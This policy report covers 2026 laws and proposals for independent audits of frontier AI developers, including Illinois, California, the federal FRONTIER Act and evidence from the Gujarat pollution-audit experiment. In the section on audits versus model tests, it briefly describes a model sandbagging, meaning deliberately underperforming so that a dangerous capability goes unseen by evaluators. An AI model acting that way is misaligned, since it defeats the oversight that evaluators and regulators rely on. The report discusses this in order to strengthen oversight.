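Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Neither of those laws requires an audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's annual audit requirement as the notable difference, and Levi and colleagues call the state unique in having one. New York makes developers adopt a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but this doesn't guarantee evaluators any customers.

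California came closer to requiring outside audits. An early version of the state's frontier law would have required them every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators. Early versions of bills on health care and companion chatbots also included audit requirements, but none of these requirements became law. In a letter opposing another bill, business groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common standards and enough resources for complex audits.

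Their argument was reasonable, but few firms will train AI auditors while no developer is required to hire one. California has tried to solve this problem by addressing the supply of auditors first.

### California licenses the sellers

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first deals with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI developers. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for approving IVOs. Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

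An IVO may not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. It may accept payment from that company at "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The law doesn't require it to publish its findings about particular companies.

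Under SB 813, nobody has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). Developers may still have a reason to hire one, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit carried out to the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in Connecticut, which is running a pilot with up to five IVOs. Virginia is only studying the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

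The second Californian law creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An organisation that only tests whether a model can hack would probably not have to register.

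Under AB 1405, registered auditors have to stay free of financial, business and employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't audit their own work, and anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months can't take part. Audit reports must explain what the auditors couldn't examine, including gaps in their access. The report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

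Auditors also pay an annual fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the register cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors split that equally, each would pay $50,000. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm, but it is a quarter of a researcher's salary in the earlier illustrations.

A duty to buy creates customers, while a licence to sell decides who may serve them. The table separates the two.

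| Rule | Must developers buy? | Do sellers need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No |
| EU code of practice | Only if they sign, with exceptions | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No |
| California SB 813 | No | Only to be designated an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | No | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, every six months | Yes |
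| White House accord | No, voluntary pledge | No |

### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act is the only proposal in the table that would both require developers to buy assessments and require the assessors who sell them to be licensed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. Very large frontier developers would have to have IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce assess every six months whether they were reducing catastrophic risks.

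The bill would also override state laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as third-party auditing, which probably includes the Illinois audit. Congress might therefore replace the Illinois rule after an evaluator has hired people in 2027 to prepare for it, and the federal rule would require a licence the evaluator doesn't yet have.

MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that the bill had not advanced, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced. MLex also quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, who expects more states to act while Congress does not. She predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Business groups think this is too soon. BSA, which represents software companies, wants California to build on national and international standards that are still developing.

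In June, Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a draft of a broader bill that would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. The protection would have helped small testers, who could not survive a large claim, but it would also have removed one of the few financial reasons for testers to be careful.

That month, Anthropic proposed stronger publication rights for evaluators than Illinois later enacted. The Californian committee's analysis quotes the company's framework, under which evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report. They would have to protect confidential information but otherwise be mostly free to publish, including concerns about the developer's conduct. Amodei separately called for compulsory outside tests of models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government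 to be able to block the release of models that failed.

The White House accord of 29 September is much weaker. According to CNBC, it is a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but a company could keep that promise by hiring an accounting firm that never tests a model, and it would face no legal penalty if it hired nobody.

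### Illustration: how much work do these rules create?

Nobody has published a list of covered developers or a price for an Illinois audit, so any estimate rests on assumptions. The low case for Illinois is five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The middle case of eight adds a few other large technology companies. The high case of 15 allows for growth, which is likely because the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is fixed while computing gets cheaper.

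The estimate for the European code covers three cases, in which four signatories each release one model a year that needs a new outside test, six release two, or ten release three. That gives four, 12 or 30 tests a year.

The low price for either kind of job is $250,000, the approximate cost of the hypothetical pre-release evaluation described earlier. The middle price is $1.1 million, which a 20-person tester would have to charge to cover its costs from fees alone. The high price is $3 million, the largest penalty in Illinois for a repeated violation. A developer that saw the penalty as only a cost would not pay much more than that, though most developers would probably pay extra to avoid openly breaking the law.

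| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per job | $250,000 | $1.1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois audits | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Outside tests under the EU code | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Illinois, per year | $1.25 million | $8.8 million | $45 million |
| EU code, per year | $1 million | $13.2 million | $90 million |
| **Total per year** | **$2.25 million** | **$22 million** | **$135 million** |

The middle total would pay for a little over three testing organizations of 20 people each, or for METR alone at the spending rate assumed earlier. Some of it would be money developers already spend, because they buy tests before many releases and could count some of those tests towards the code. If the FRONTIER Act replaced the Illinois audit with two assessments a year for the same eight companies, the middle total would rise to about $31 million.

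Revenue from these rules can't justify the prices investors have paid for testing companies. Even if Irregular won every job in the high case, it would earn less than a third of the $460 million a year that its latest valuation was estimated to require.

### Accountants against specialists

The Illinois law's requirements for auditors suit accounting firms. An auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm can meet the second condition by hiring a few specialists or using a small evaluator as a subcontractor. A small evaluator would find it harder to adopt an audit firm's habits, such as documenting every step for a possible court case.

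California gives licensed accountants a more direct advantage. They automatically satisfy AB 1405's rules on independence and report content if they follow their own profession's standards. If an accountant breaks the law, the agency refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, whereas it can remove other auditors from the register directly. The profession's standards are demanding, but accountants already have systems for meeting them, while other auditors have to build new ones.

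Large firms have more staff than small evaluators and usually carry insurance against professional mistakes. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify the results. If a developer's model later caused a disaster, investors and victims might sue the tester, and one with $3.3 million in reserve could not defend itself for long.

Some of the best-known specialists would struggle to meet the independence rules. Irregular designs defences for developers, SecureBio has supplied training data to make models safer, and Apollo helped OpenAI develop a method against scheming. California's ban on auditing one's own work could keep each of them out of a covered audit that included those projects. METR has a different problem because it takes no money from developers. Illinois allows a developer to pay its auditor but doesn't require it, so METR could do an audit for free, but its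 donors would then be funding work that some of the world's richest companies are legally obliged to have done.

Large firms will most likely sign the contracts and have specialists do the technical part, as already happens in some government work. If specialists received 30% of the middle estimate for Illinois, they would share about $2.6 million a year. That would cover about 40% of the costs of one 20-person testing organization, and the large firms would decide which specialists got the money.

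### Could audits displace tests of models?

An auditor can approve a developer's procedures without learning whether its model is dangerous. For example, a developer's framework might promise extra safeguards for any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its staff test a model, the model appears to lack that ability, and a senior manager approves the release. The auditor finds the test result, the signature and the minutes of the meeting, and reports that the company complied. If the model deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging), or if even a model with the ability could easily fail the test, the audit may miss the problem because the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test.

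The Illinois law encourages some outside testing. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise the third parties' involvement when they release a model. A developer that promises such tests in its framework has to carry them out, and the auditor will check that it does. Developers could limit this obligation by promising very little testing.

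Audits might take resources away from testing even if lawmakers don't intend it. A developer that can advertise a clean audit has less need for a second outside opinion. Accounting firms that win audit work will look for people who understand frontier models, and they can afford to hire them away from small evaluators. Donors might conclude that the law now covers the problem. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, warn that evaluation could be reduced to "streamlined checklists" with little scientific rigour.

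Audits are still useful, as long as people do not mistake them for tests of the model. An Illinois auditor will have to check whether a developer follows its own safety commitments, and none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors was due to do that.

Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluators would gain bargaining power only if the law required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they should be. Illinois guarantees the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum number of days with an unreleased model, which SecureBio lacked when it tested Astra.

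The new rules also do little for people who test for everyday harms. The Illinois rules and the FRONTIER Act cover catastrophic risks, which most donors to evaluators also focus on. Kalkar and colleagues would like IVOs to examine how AI works in places such as schools and hospitals, where the same model may be harmless for one task and risky for another. In the versions before the legislature in July 2026, two Californian bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have required yearly audits of companion chatbots. Either bill would have created work for testers who study harm to users, with many more potential customers than there are frontier developers.

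### Does a licence prevent lenient testing?

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, sponsored SB 813 and helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. A licensed evaluator that does this risks losing its whole business as well as its reputation.

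The threat of losing a licence deters lenient reports more when the evaluator has more clients. Suppose an evaluator earns $1.1 million a year from each of four developers, and an honest but harsh report would certainly lose it one of them. A lenient report would keep that client but risk the licence, and so all $4.4 million. An evaluator that cared only about next year's income would write the honest report if the chance of losing its licence for leniency were above 25%. With ten equal clients, the chance would only have to be above 10%. With one client, the honest report would lose the evaluator all its income, so even the certainty of losing its licence for leniency would only make the two choices equal.

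Licensing works worst for evaluators that get most of their revenue from a few clients. Accounting firms with thousands of other customers have more to lose from a scandal. They might also feel less pressure to please one developer, unless they also sell that developer other services.

The regulator also has to catch lenient reports, which may be hard to tell from honest mistakes. AB 1405 relies mainly on people reporting misconduct, and it protects auditors' employees who do. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending an IVO that consider failings such as misrepresentation and conflicts of interest. Neither law requires the state to repeat any of the work. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a supervisor inspect a random selection of finished evaluations, which would make lenient reports more likely to be caught even without a whistleblower.

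Even with licensing, developers still choose their evaluators. If California approves ten IVOs, each with its own methods, a developer can hire the one whose methods it finds easiest to satisfy. That IVO may be honest, but others will notice which methods attract customers, and the standard of testing could fall without anyone breaking a rule. Illinois has the same weakness and no licence to revoke, although its attorney general can pursue a developer that hires an auditor without the required competence.

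Fathom is right that a licence would make blatant rubber-stamping riskier for the evaluator, but a licence is much less likely to stop a developer from shopping around among approved evaluators. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues would have a separate body assign evaluators and pay them from compulsory company fees.

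## Who should pay the auditor: evidence and proposals

The American state laws on audits and licences let developers choose and pay whoever checks them. How much this matters depends on whether payment changes what testers report. There is little direct evidence from AI, but other industries have had the same arrangement for decades, and economists have run a large experiment in one of them.

### From fee to finding

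The argument against having the tested company pay is that it gives the tester a reason to soften its reports. The company chooses its tester and can switch to another next time without giving a reason, and its fees make up a noticeable share of the tester's income. The tester therefore expects a harsh report to lose it money on average, and will sometimes write a milder one.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. For example, a company can't replace a tester that a regulator assigns to it, and a tester can easily withstand losing a client that supplies 1% of its income. The last claim is the easiest to dispute because it is about how people behave, but it doesn't require anyone to lie. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than 20 organisations, points out that bias towards a client can be unconscious. An evaluator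 has to decide how many attempts to give a model, whether an odd answer counts as deception and what goes into the summary. Each decision can slightly favour the client without anyone noticing.

As with licensed evaluators, the company's power to choose its tester would matter even if no tester ever softened its findings, because lenient testers could attract more work than strict ones.

### Illustration: the price of candour

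Suppose a tester has an income of $5 million a year, and one developer supplies 40% of it, or $2 million. The tester finds something embarrassing to the developer, and reporting it plainly would make the developer 25 percentage points more likely to leave. The tester's expected loss from reporting it is $500,000 a year (25% of $2 million), enough to pay for two researchers at the rates used earlier. If the developer supplied only 10% of the tester's income, the expected loss would be $125,000 a year.

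The average loss probably understates the pressure on the tester, because the tester loses either nothing or $2 million. The 20-person tester in the earlier illustration had to cut half its staff after losing 40% of its income.

The usual reply is that a tester's reputation is worth more than any client. Suppose a lenient report would keep the developer, worth $500,000, but the tester's other clients, worth $3 million, would all leave if they found out. The tester would then expect to lose money by being lenient if the chance of discovery were above one in six.

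This reply is strong when someone is likely to discover the leniency and the other clients want accurate reports. A bank that buys advice on which model to use wants accuracy, and so do most donors. Other developers may not, and some might hire a tester because of its reputation for leniency. Discovery is also unlikely when the finding is about an unreleased model that nobody else has tested. Reputation therefore protects public rankings of released models much better than confidential work before a launch.

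### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire private auditors. The auditors measured air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

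The system had strong formal safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Proper measurements at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

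The researchers worked with the board and included all 473 eligible factories in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 of these at random and changed their audits in four ways. They assigned auditors at random, so factories could not choose them. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, measured against these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

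The other 240 factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges made unannounced checks at a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. The table shows the results. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Factory hires auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust and soot readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
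| Repeat checks of dust and soot just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust and soot, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory in the new system than at one that had hired it. This result is the most useful for the argument about payment because it suggests that the improvement came from changing firms' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

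Factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Giving less weight to a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, but Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

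The share of factories' readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

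### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers in Gujarat introduced assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks together, and their sample was too small to test each change separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each one contributed, and it doesn't prove that a central pool would work on its own.

The evidence about the new system's individual parts is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, pollution reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump elsewhere. The accuracy bonus is the obvious explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at an ordinary factory also became more accurate at such factories, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

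Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could pocket the extra money. Checks would do little if factories could still hire lenient auditors, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the measurements. They add that the benefits might have faded after two years, for example if the checkers had begun to collude with the auditors.

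The researchers tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution control, and its benefits at $7,300. They note that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Bonds and company accounts

Credit rating agencies usually charge the borrowers they rate. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis could ask another agency. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

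Many people misjudged American house prices, so the crisis alone doesn't prove that fees caused the errors. Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers appeared to have more business at stake, which fits the prediction that a larger client causes more bias.

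Financial auditing has had similar scandals. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic creates a similar conflict on a larger scale.

After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the US securities regulator had testified in favour. Britain requires this of listed companies. In both countries the company still hires and pays the auditor. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently.

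Accountancy has functioned for decades on client fees, but only with inspections, penalties and enough clients that an auditor can afford to lose one. AI evaluators have few clients, and no one inspects their work.

### From factories to AI models

Lenient auditing was probably a much worse problem in Gujarat than it is in AI. Auditors there sold reports for less than it cost to take the measurements, whereas several AI evaluators have published criticism of developers that pay them. But nobody has rechecked a random sample of AI evaluations, so the share of lenient ones is unknown. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think that payment biases AI evaluations, but it doesn't show by how much.

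The small number of developers makes the bias harder to avoid. A tester that earned all its income from five developers, in equal shares, would depend on each for 20%. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below these levels. To keep five developers at 10% each, a tester would have to earn half its income elsewhere.

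There are also few testers to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. The researchers in Gujarat, by contrast, had more willing auditors than they needed. If only two teams can properly test whether a model helps with bioweapons, and one is ruled out because it helped design the model's safeguards, random assignment can only pick the other.

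The repeat checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. In Gujarat, the checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is likely to deceive people, and two good teams might test for it in quite different ways. Even an identical test can produce different results. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a model may answer the same question differently by chance or after a change in its settings.

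Suppose two honest testers each give a model 100 attempts at a dangerous task that it completes 24% of the time. One might record 20 successes and the other 28. If the limit for release were 25%, they would reach opposite verdicts. A gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one pair of tests in five. With 1,000 attempts each, a gap of eight percentage points would almost never occur by chance. But at $300 an attempt, the price limit in one of Epoch's benchmarks, repeating the 1,000-attempt test once would cost $300,000.

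Checkers could still do a lot at lower cost by rereading a sample of the model's answers, confirming that the tester ran the attempts it reported, and seeing whether the summary matches the results. These checks would catch a report that left out bad news, but they would be less likely to catch a tester that chose easy tasks or gave up early. Paying testers for agreement with the checkers, as in Gujarat, might also discourage testers from trying new methods, which is how they find unexpected problems.

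Assigning testers and paying them centrally doesn't guarantee them access to the model either. METR softened parts of a report to preserve its relationships with companies that paid it nothing, and a fund can't remove that incentive unless developers have to give access to whichever tester it sends. Somebody also has to act on what the testers find. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the board had cut off utilities at about 10% of the factories. The European Commission has comparable power over AI developers, but no American body described so far can routinely stop a release because an outside tester found a danger.

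### Proposals for AI

The proposals below differ mainly in how much control they leave with the developer.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers voluntarily, and philanthropists | The fund |
| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | A committee independent of developers and testers |
| Appointment by a regulator | The developer under review | The regulator |
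| Payment by insurers | Insurers | The insurer |
| Independence rules | Usually the developer or donors | Usually the developer |

### A pooled fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditor. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set standards for testers, select and pay them, and move them to a different developer after a set period.

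If five companies each paid $30 million a year, the fund would have $150 million a year, enough for 22 testing organisations like the 20-person one in the earlier illustrations. Those organisations would need 440 people, probably more than the whole field employed when Brundage and colleagues made their estimate. The fund would therefore run out of qualified testers before it ran out of money, and would have to spend some of the money on training more.

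Under the formula, a developer that rents computing from a cloud company might pay much less than a rival that builds data centres, because it has little capital spending of its own. Companies would also decide which of their spending counted as general-purpose AI. A charge based on total computing costs would be fairer, though harder to verify.

The larger weakness is that contributions are voluntary. A developer that disliked the fund's testers could stop paying, and the fund might choose more lenient testers to prevent this. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They praised the AI Safety Fund's original independent management, which had already ended.

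Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust. Meta put in $130 million, which was meant to last six years and which it couldn't take back. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for more money when the trust runs low. An AI fund with several years' contributions paid in advance would have similar protection from its contributors, but it would still need more money from them when the fund ran low.

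### A levy and an independent administrator

Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make the payments compulsory. Their precedents include the fees that fund America's accounting oversight board and those that drug companies pay towards government review of new medicines. AI companies would pay in advance on a sliding scale. A separate administrator would hold the money, and neither developers nor evaluators could help govern it.

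Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan. A committee would compare costs only among technically adequate bids, and would rotate the work or hold a competition among qualified evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The evaluator would receive its fee as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. It would earn nothing extra for finding more failures, so it would have no reason to exaggerate.

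The administrator would also keep a reserve to repeat evaluations and investigate incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work. The reserve is the part of the plan most like Gujarat's repeat checks. Setting the money aside in advance would make it harder to cut when budgets were tight.

A levy would remove the developer's power to drop a tester but might give the administrator too much power over all of them. If the earlier tester with $5 million a year got all its income from the levy, and a harsh report carried even a 10% chance of the tester being dropped, publishing that report would again cost it an expected $500,000. The administrator would therefore have to be much less likely than a developer to drop a tester over a harsh report. Fixed terms for the committee, published reasons for its choices and some income for testers from donors would help.

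The emphasis on plans creates a smaller problem, because an evaluator paid by the stage may prefer to finish its approved plan even when it finds something unexpected. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators depart from their plans if they documented and justified the changes, and Brundage and colleagues stress that auditors should be free to widen their inquiry in such cases. For evaluators to use that freedom, the administrator would need to pay promptly for the extra work.

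### Appointment by a regulator, or payment by insurers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a bank or other financial firm by a "skilled person". The authority can appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so, and the firm pays either way. An AI regulator with the same power wouldn't need a permanent fund, and paying would give the developer little influence over a reviewer it hadn't chosen.

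These reviews happen only when the regulator asks for one, so it has to suspect a problem first. Kalkar and colleagues add that lawmakers would have to define what justifies a review. The appointments could also become political. A government could appoint lenient reviewers because it wants its country's developers to win a race, or harsh ones because it has a grudge against a developer.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention as payers, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This incentive works well for ordinary harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but less well for catastrophes. An insurer's loss normally stops at the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for a careful estimate of damage far above that limit. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks may be global and that insurance would need the support of strong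 liability laws. Without such laws, developers would have less need to buy cover.

### Rules for testers that developers still pay

Most evaluators can't wait for a levy. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its minimum conditions for outside evaluations, in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also calls for evaluators to choose their own methods, so that they aren't limited to confirming the developer's tests.

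*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends keeping audits separate from consulting, avoiding heavy dependence on one client, and imposing a waiting period on staff who move between auditors and developers in either direction. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Specialists who own shares could still contribute if they disclosed them, because a complete ban might leave too few qualified people. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for the evaluator that accepts the weakest terms.

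The paper also defines four levels of assurance, which describe how much an auditor has had to trust the company. The lowest is the best current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Stating the level would help readers, since an evaluator that takes no fees may still have seen very little.

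These rules are the easiest of the proposals to adopt and change the least. They would forbid the $5 million tester from taking a bonus for a mild report and make it disclose that one client provides 40% of its revenue. A candid report would still cost the tester an expected $500,000, because the developer could still leave. Readers who know about the client can discount the report, but they can't tell by how much. The limit on dependence would do more, but it's doubtful that any tester could meet it.

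Evaluators also have a stake in the rules they write. METR, SecureBio and Transluce helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch. Evaluators know the work better than anyone else, but they would find it awkward to adopt a rule that excluded most of their colleagues.

Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular payment model because there was so little evidence, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. A few developers could run a trial without a new law. They could give a year's testing budget to an outside body, which would pick a qualified evaluator at random for each release and have a second team recheck one evaluation in five. The trial would show whether developers would accept a tester they hadn't chosen, and how often a second team reached the same conclusion. With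 perhaps a dozen releases a year, though, it could never measure bias as precisely as the Gujarat experiment did.
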